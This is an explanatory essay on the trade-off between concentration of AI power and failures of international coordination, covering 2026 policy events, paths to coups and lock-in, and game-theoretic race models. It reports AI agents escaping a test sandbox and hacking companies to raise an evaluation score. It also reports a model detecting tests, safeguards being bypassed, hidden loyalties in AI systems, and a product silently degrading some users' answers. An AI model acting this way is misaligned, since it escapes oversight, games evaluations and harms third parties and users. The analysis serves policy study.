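# Concentration of AI Capability and the Difficulty of International Coordination: Two Risks Compared

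## The two risks and why they are weighed against each other

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write software, do mathematics and increasingly carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Two fears shape policy towards them. One is that a few companies, governments or people will control the technology and, through it, everyone else. The other is that rival states and developers will fail to agree on limits and race each other into a catastrophe that none of them wanted. These fears conflict because people worried about the race want an authority strong enough to slow it down, while people worried about concentrated power would see that authority as an example of what they fear.

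### What frontier AI takes to build

A developer makes a frontier model by training it, which means running a program over an enormous body of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters) until the model does well. Compute is the processing power that this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it: the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that can each manage 10^15 operations per second, and keep them at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days. The total comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. (These are round numbers for illustration and describe no particular model.)

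Advanced AI chips are scarce. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI, though it said this while defending export controls on chips and so had a reason to stress the point. Luisa Rodriguez, in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise describes more computing power as one of the main ways companies have made their models smarter. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent, which leaves some 5 per cent for everyone else. It gives no source for these figures, so they are only a rough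 guide.

The field is narrower still among companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote in September 2026 that two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), dominate the frontier. He doubts that the others will catch up, including Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. How far behind the Chinese companies are is disputed, and the answer affects whether the West would lose its lead if it slowed down. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for that to happen. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories trail badly in compute but are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Early in 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power, which at least shows that a lead in compute is not the same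 as a lead in capability.

Being at the frontier also helps a company pay to stay there. According to Rodriguez, the company with the better model wins customers, investors and the best researchers. Anthropic is now preparing a stock-market listing, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express predicts that the listing will value the company at more than two trillion dollars.

Nobody has yet built artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. People inside AI companies worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This has partly begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models have gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code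 at major AI companies. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says that its agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

### The two risks

Capability concentration, in which few actors can build or use the most capable AI, already exists. The risk is *power* concentration, in which a few people can make the decisions that matter to everyone and no court, electorate, rival or subordinate can stop them. Those people might run a company or a government, or belong to an inner circle of either. The worst version is lock-in, a political order that has become very hard to reverse. Critics worry about concentrated power, and so does Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that he named excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of two major risks from AI, alongside loss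 of control. Concentrated capability does not by itself give anyone this kind of power. Very few companies can build a large passenger jet, for example, and they do not govern us. A lead in AI capability would lead to such power only through several further steps, any of which might fail.

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month on it, according to Rodriguez. If one of those rivals had fully automated its research, it could gain several months, because thousands of copies of the system would be working around the clock. So each company may believe that a slower pace would be safer for everyone, but none wants to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the textbook case in which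 two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. States are in a similar position, but they also have armies. The race is a coordination failure only if a better joint outcome exists, so someone who thinks that extra time would not make AI safer can deny that it is one.

The two risks are better thought of as separate questions, how many developers there are and whether they coordinate, than as opposite ends of one line from tyranny to chaos.

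| | Uncoordinated | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | A race between two giants. Both risks are high: neither side can slow down safely, and the winner faces no equal. | A cartel, or one joint project. The race eases, but power is concentrated unless outsiders can check the members. |
| **Many developers** | An open scramble. Power starts out spread, but nobody can slow the field, and one careless developer can endanger the rest. | An agreement among many states, with checks on whoever enforces it. Possibly neither risk is high. |

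The world of late 2026 is in or near the top left. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share is a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and Kumari notes that if the United States and China remain dominant, their decisions could shape how the rest of the world governs AI. From that position, a policy that lowers both risks is at least conceivable.

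The table is incomplete because it counts developers, while power concentration depends on the checks on them. Two companies under strong courts and regulators may be less dangerous than twenty that all answer to one ruler. The bottom-right cell is the most attractive of the four, but it may also be the hardest to reach, because fifty parties have more trouble agreeing than two.

### Pacing and halting

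Proposals for slowing AI involve either pacing or a halt. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A halt is a ban on developing AI beyond a set level, for a fixed or indefinite time. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill for a halt. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, it would ban superintelligence and set 20-year prison sentences for people working on it. Rodriguez points out that even if governments banned more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's models exactly as they do now.

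Pacing can work through checkpoints or through a speed limit. Under checkpoints, a company builds freely until its model shows some dangerous capability, such as great skill at hacking, and then has to prove that it can keep the model under control before going further, so the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. Checkpoints are only as reliable as the safety tests behind them, and Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A speed limit caps the compute that any company may use to train one model and raises the cap slowly. It depends less on the tests, but engineers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute. It is also unclear what either method should be measured against. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, but that "pacing" is still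 a better idea than "pause".

### How the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios, Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

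A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signers the next day and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. By 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed things up. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

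The signers asked for the means of slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, rather than for a slowdown now. On rival states, they assumed that the work has to be international, though they addressed the request to one government. On concentrated power, they left open who would hold the tools and decide when to use them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. A person could accept the first two claims and still reject the third because they distrust whoever would control the tools.

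In September a young Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that the companies were racing to create something that could destroy humanity, and this time the warning reached national news. Days later his former chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for having changed his mind about slowing down. Recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up the whole field, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

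1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone and at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, since competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion.
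3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

In the essay, Amodei presents rival states mostly as a danger. He writes that a developer who declines to build AI may be placing it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he promises that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. He wants restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a new model on the outputs of someone else's), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI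 development*. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking America to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. These aims are less contradictory than they sound, because a country that is a year ahead can slow down for up to a year before its rival catches up, and a bigger lead allows a longer slowdown. The problem is that China would have to accept the chip controls and still want to cooperate.

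Amodei says much less about concentrated power at home. The risks he lists at the start are loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, but not the danger that AI might give his own company or government too much power. He does write that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that pacing would give the public time to deliberate. Karpf's main complaint is that Amodei leaves this danger off the list. He agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but asks why the head of the company winning that race should set its speed.

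The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, but the governments in Washington and Beijing were much less enthusiastic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also opposed a halt more firmly, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

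### The two claims that set the risks against each other

If a well-checked agreement could lower both risks, there would be little to weigh. Two claims stand in its way.

People who claim that *someone must win* argue that rival states will not bind themselves, or will cheat if they do. They conclude that somebody will build the most powerful AI whatever anyone else decides, and that whoever does so first will gain an advantage the others cannot make up, so it had better be their own side. Kumari quotes President Trump's version, "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts part of the argument, since he thinks a pause infeasible and an authoritarian lead intolerable, but he does not accept all of it, or he would have no use for a third step. People who hold the full claim end up accepting capability concentration as necessary for safety, provided that it is in the right hands.

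The claim that coordination needs *a power too great to trust* rests on the opposite assumption, that an agreement might work. Because a single hidden project could defeat the agreement, its enforcer would need to monitor every large data centre on Earth and be able to shut any of them down. It might also become the only body allowed to run the most capable systems, and nobody would be left to restrain it. People who hold this claim would rather live with the race. A milder worry is capture, in which an industry takes over the rules meant to restrain it. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation, as a rule, ends up serving the industry. Capture is a reason to design institutions better, whereas the strong claim is that no design would be good enough.

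The two claims often appear together because they recommend much the same policy, which is to keep building. But they are hard to reconcile, because anyone who says that one side must win has to trust the winner with something close to the power that the other claim says nobody should have. Bauschard (2026) takes up this problem in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal lead on a frontier model becomes military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics still matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

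## How a lead in AI could become power over everyone else

Bauschard asked how a marginal lead on a frontier model becomes domination. The fullest answer so far is that AI would free its owners from needing other people's cooperation, might widen their lead by speeding up research, and could then let them take over governments, outgrow every other economy or mislead the people who would object. How close the world already is to this depends partly on what counts as a lead, because people use "concentration" to mean three different things.

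### Building, running and controlling AI

Concentration of development means few organisations build the most capable models. Concentration of service provision means few organisations run those models for everyone else, which takes large data centres but few researchers. Concentration of control means few people decide what the models do. Any of these can be high while another is low. For example, if only one company could build the best model but it published the parameters, thousands of firms could run that model and adapt it to purposes the company had never thought of.

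Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 partly fit this pattern when it came out on 9 June 2026. Anthropic alone built it, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to it through their clouds. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the model reached hundreds of millions of people, each of whom could use it for their own purposes within the company's limits.

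Users could not always see those limits. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski is not neutral, since he is campaigning for an open research commons as an alternative to the big companies. But he makes a fair point that the decision itself was less of a problem than Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

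### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times.

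Accounts of who lost access differ because the order affected more people than it covered. Lutnick restricted only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. But the order took effect immediately, and as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running.

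| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few partners, for defensive cybersecurity |
| 12 June | Commerce demands licences for foreign access; Anthropic disables both | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of trusted partners | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
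| 30 June to 1 July | Commerce lifts the controls; Anthropic restores access | The public | The approved American organisations, with talks on readmitting other partners |

Amazon researchers had prompted this by getting around Fable 5's safeguards and having it identify software vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic replied that it had tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company ran that test in its own defence, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter.

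So one official was able to decide, by private letter, who could use a frontier model. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. It is unclear whether the law applies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls regulate what crosses a border, whereas people abroad use these models over the internet while the models stay in the United States. Negotiation ended the dispute without settling whether the law applies. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

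OpenAI agreed to a mere request to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It said it hoped such a process would not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, and this process did not meet that standard.

Still, Lutnick's power was mostly to withhold access. He could not use Fable 5 to make anyone do anything, and the public had it back in under three weeks. People outside the United States have less reason to feel reassured, since they have no vote over decisions in Washington. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on those decisions.

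Lutnick also needed Anthropic's staff to carry out his order, and they might have refused. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, and the company sued. The argument that AI could concentrate power starts from a situation in which nobody can refuse.

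### When rulers no longer need people

Large projects and companies need many workers, and someone has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Governments also have a reason to look after their citizens, because contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself, and elections would be one of the few remaining checks on it.

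About half of world output, some 50 trillion dollars a year, now goes to pay for human labour, and the owners of AI that did the same work could collect much of that money. AI companies that replaced their own employees with AI would also have fewer people who might object to an order or report it to the outside world.

The timing of all this is uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the survey's 50 per cent date was 2116. A gap of 69 years between such similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either date. People might move into work AI cannot do, and if the economy came to depend on that work, they would have more bargaining power than before. 80,000 Hours accepts this but suspects it would not last.

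The political argument does not require full automation, though. A ruler who could replace soldiers, police, tax officials and engineers would no longer need the people best placed to stop a seizure of power, even if nurses and plumbers still had jobs.

### How a lead could widen

Whether recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, the doublings come faster and faster. If each takes more than twice as much, they come further apart and progress slows.

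When AI progress accelerates, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is a single number that can double, and that a rival is always exactly six months behind. While capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If successive doublings instead take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then one and a half, the leader finishes its fourth doubling before the rival finishes its second, and the leader's AI is then nearly five times as capable. The rival still reaches the same point six months later. So unless the acceleration continues, the larger lead is temporary, and the leader has to use it to gain a lasting advantage.

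Researchers do not agree that the loop would be strong. In the survey 80,000 Hours cites, the median researcher put the chance of explosive progress two years after machines reach human level at 20 per cent. Even a very clever researcher needs chips and time to run experiments. Progress might also depend less on enormous training runs and more on the compute a model uses while it answers, which 80,000 Hours thinks could let more companies reach the frontier.

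Competitors also catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or spying on it. But a company that has handed its research over to AI has few people left for a rival to hire or bribe, so automation might slow these leaks as well as speed up the leader's research.

If the loop is weak, a takeover by a single company becomes much less likely. The risk of a takeover by a government falls less, because governments already command armies and police forces and could replace the people in them with AI no better than what other countries have.

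### Seizing institutions

A group with a technical lead in AI could use it to take control of a government through a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed when the rest of the army stands aside because it fears bloodshed, is confused or thinks the plotters have already won. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and one likely reason is that too many people would refuse to go along.

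AI soldiers trained to obey one official rather than the law would not refuse that official's illegal orders. An attacker with a big enough lead in hacking might take the soldiers over or disable them. The soldiers might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to work as intended while covertly serving one person or group. Since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, such a loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next until it reached the systems that governments and armies use.

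The research organisation Forethought has published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a long treatment of this danger by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two works should not count as independent support for each other.

So far there is little evidence of secret loyalties. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but only basic ones that are easy to detect. Auditors can test a model in a wide range of situations, study its internal workings and search its training data for anything odd. To do this, they need access from the developer and good enough tools, and they may not have those tools if one company is far ahead of everyone else.

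A would-be usurper also has to trust the AI. Agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face might help stage a coup and then not hand over the country. 80,000 Hours thinks that fear of this could deter plotters, but one who underestimated the danger would go ahead and might give command of an army to AI that nobody controls.

### Outgrowing everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. People usually imagine a military lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, asks whether economic growth alone would be enough.

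Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the bigger one grows faster and its share of the total rises. In the simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size Y, so dY/dt = aY². An economy that starts at size Y₀ then has size Y₀/(1 − aY₀t) after t years. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output, growing at 6 per cent a year, and everyone else together starts with 40 units, growing at 4 per cent, which makes a equal to 0.001. After 15 years the leader has 600 units and the others have 100, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. Eighteen months later it is 98 per cent. The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, which no real economy can do, so whether the leader would become this dominant depends on how long the acceleration lasts before something stops it.

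The leader gains ground in this example because it starts with more than half of the total. A country with a quarter of world output would lose ground if the rest of the world acted as a single economy, and no country today has more than a quarter. 80,000 Hours lists a starting share above one half among the conditions for outgrowing the world. The leader would also have to give up gains from trade, keep its technology from spreading abroad and not worry about setting a precedent for factions at home. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, "but only if it was trying hard to do so". Such an effort would be hard to hide, and other countries could respond with an embargo or an attack while they were still strong enough.

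A company is much further from having revenue equal to half of world output. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output. To reach half, a company would need something like a monopoly on AI that could replace most workers, and a government willing to leave the monopoly alone.

### Controlling what people know

Almost everyone would lose if a small group took over, including most people who are powerful now, so they have strong reason to stop it if they notice in time. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why they might not notice in time. Companies and governments could keep their best systems secret. Events could move too fast for anyone without such systems to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them, perhaps without anyone intending it. A group that deliberately sought such influence could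 aim a personalised lobbying campaign at every member of a legislature.

80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of the argument and doubts that it would be enough on its own. Anthropic's abandoned policy of silently giving some users worse answers is a small real example. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West argued in early 2024 that a handful of firms had for over a decade influenced what AI researchers work on, what advances their careers and what counts as progress. If she is right, some of the experts the public would rely on for warnings already depend on the companies they would be warning about. Her article is a short position piece, though, and does not try to measure this influence.

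Courts, legislatures, the press and voters are obstacles to all three routes to power, and the people who run these institutions will fight to keep what power they have. The June suspension suggests that a company trying to take over a country would not get far at present, since the government shut down Anthropic's best models with one letter. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the official with the authority to send such letters wanted to seize power. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

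### Why it might be permanent

Strikes, revolts, foreign armies and the deaths of rulers have ended tyrannies in the past. AI might remove each of these threats. If machines did all the work and fighting, people would have no labour to withhold and no force to use. A government run by AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. A state that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours adds that a tyranny might last even if several powers survived, because AI could let states bind themselves permanently, and one state might use threats to make the others recognise its regime for good.

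All of this assumes that AI will follow its instructions faithfully for generations, in circumstances nobody foresaw when giving them. That is a lot to expect when developers cannot yet keep AI inside a test environment. The rulers might also turn on one another, as juntas often do. So "permanent" may be too strong a word. But a regime would not need perfectly reliable AI to last a few hundred years, and that would be bad enough for the people living under it.

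How bad this would be depends on who rules. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, and people willing to seize power are unlikely to be especially ethical. But rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, and AI might create so much wealth that they could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. 80,000 Hours does not find this argument very persuasive, because nothing would oblige them to stay generous once it became inconvenient. Even well-meaning rulers might make moral errors they don't recognize permanent, as the Romans could have done with slavery.

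The same profile considers a more serious argument for concentrated power, which is that a single developer with no competitors would not have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. It replies that the struggle to become that developer would raise the stakes of the race, and that people afraid of losing would take risks they would otherwise avoid.

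## What goes wrong when developers and states do not coordinate

Fear of losing can lead rivals to take risks that each would rather nobody took. Whether this describes the AI race depends on how developers and governments rank the possible outcomes, especially whether they would rather race ahead while their rivals are cautious or have everyone slow down.

### When a race is a coordination failure

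An outcome is a coordination failure only if the parties could have jointly reached another outcome that they all preferred. If one government would rather race and win than move slowly alongside its rivals, their interests conflict, and better communication will not remove that conflict.

The definition of coordination failure counts only the interests of the parties, here developers or states. Two companies might both be happy with a race that endangers the public. That would be a good reason to regulate them, but it would not be a coordination failure. They might also coordinate successfully in ways that harm the public, as price-fixers do.

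A coordination failure is also different from the lack of a treaty. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will, and the bank fails although everyone would have been better off waiting. Deposit insurance largely solved this problem without any agreement among depositors, because insured depositors have no reason to join a run. States do have a treaty against biological weapons, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) cites research on how verification failures have left it largely ineffective.

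### Four outcomes for two rivals

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to race or hold back. A rival's payoff is R if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R (10) | S (0) |
| **Race** | T (6) | P (3) |

Suppose each side can race or hold back. A side gets T if it races alone, R if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone. Racing dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does, if T exceeds R and P exceeds S. If R also exceeds P, this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get P although both could have had R. Trust does not help, because a side certain that its rival would hold back would still race.

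If R exceeds T, as in the table, racing makes sense only as protection against a rival who races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, everyone racing or everyone holding back, because nobody wants to be the only one doing either. A bank run has the same structure.

Let q be the chance that the other side restrains. Restraint is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), which rearranges to:

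q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the numbers above, the threshold is 3 / (4 + 3), or about 43 per cent. A rival who puts q at 50 per cent expects 5 from restraint and 4.5 from racing, while one who puts it at 40 per cent expects 4 from restraint and 4.2 from racing. So two governments could both prefer joint restraint and still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

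The threshold depends on people's fears. It rises to 67 per cent if being left behind would be so bad that S is −5, and falls to 20 per cent if a race looks so dangerous that P is only 1. A reliable way of catching cheats would also lower the threshold, by making racing alone less attractive.

### How much safety survives a race

Real developers can also choose how much safety work to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

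A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting corners when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues then solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

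Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

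If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams cut more corners. If every team knows every capability, the best team wins and has to be only reckless enough to discourage the runner-up. With a lead of Δ it can afford s = Δ/e. Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is larger |
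|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

For example, setting µ to 1 gives these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
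|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk always falls when there is less enmity between teams or when µ, the importance of skill, is larger. More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

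Surprisingly, the outcome in the model is always safest when developers do not know how capable their rivals are. This result concerns openness between AI companies about their capabilities. It does not cover inspections to confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises, because the model does not include such promises.

Besides leaving out promises, the model assumes that teams cannot buy capability, that safety always reduces speed, that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and that there is a single race with a single winner. Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which makes sense in a model where an accident is the only thing that can go wrong. The model does not consider what a merged team might do with its power, except as reflected in the losers' enmity.

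### The harms attributed to racing

The most direct harm is that developers do less safety work. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. More recently, according to Rodriguez, the people testing OpenAI's Astra model told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Competition is an obvious explanation for both, but not the only one. OpenAI says it needs faster, more automated tests because it now releases models more often, and such tests could in principle be just as good.

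A race could also make it more likely that people lose control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has actually reached. The developer has to stop when the second is about to overtake the first. Much of safety research consists of measuring how close that moment is, but the measurements are of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop. Racing also gives safety researchers less time. If it doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

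People who favour racing reply that safety research needs frontier models, both to study and to use as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but point out that better models can do little to speed up a legislature or a negotiation between governments.

A lack of coordination could also lead to war. If governments believe that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will dominate the others, they have a reason to attack a rival that is close to building it, especially if that rival cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI-assisted intelligence could locate submarines and missiles, autonomous weapons could disable command centres, and faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to contact each other. A country that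 merely suspects its rival of having such abilities might put its own weapons on hair-trigger alert. These risks are inferred from incentives, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence about safety testing, but the harm would be far greater.

### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Its premises are that someone could soon build AGI, that whoever controls it will have a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Another is that AGI would bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases, which are better to have earlier.

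They express this case as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs in three steps. In the letters used above, and with the confidence threshold worked out for each step, their argument looks like this:

| Assumption | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
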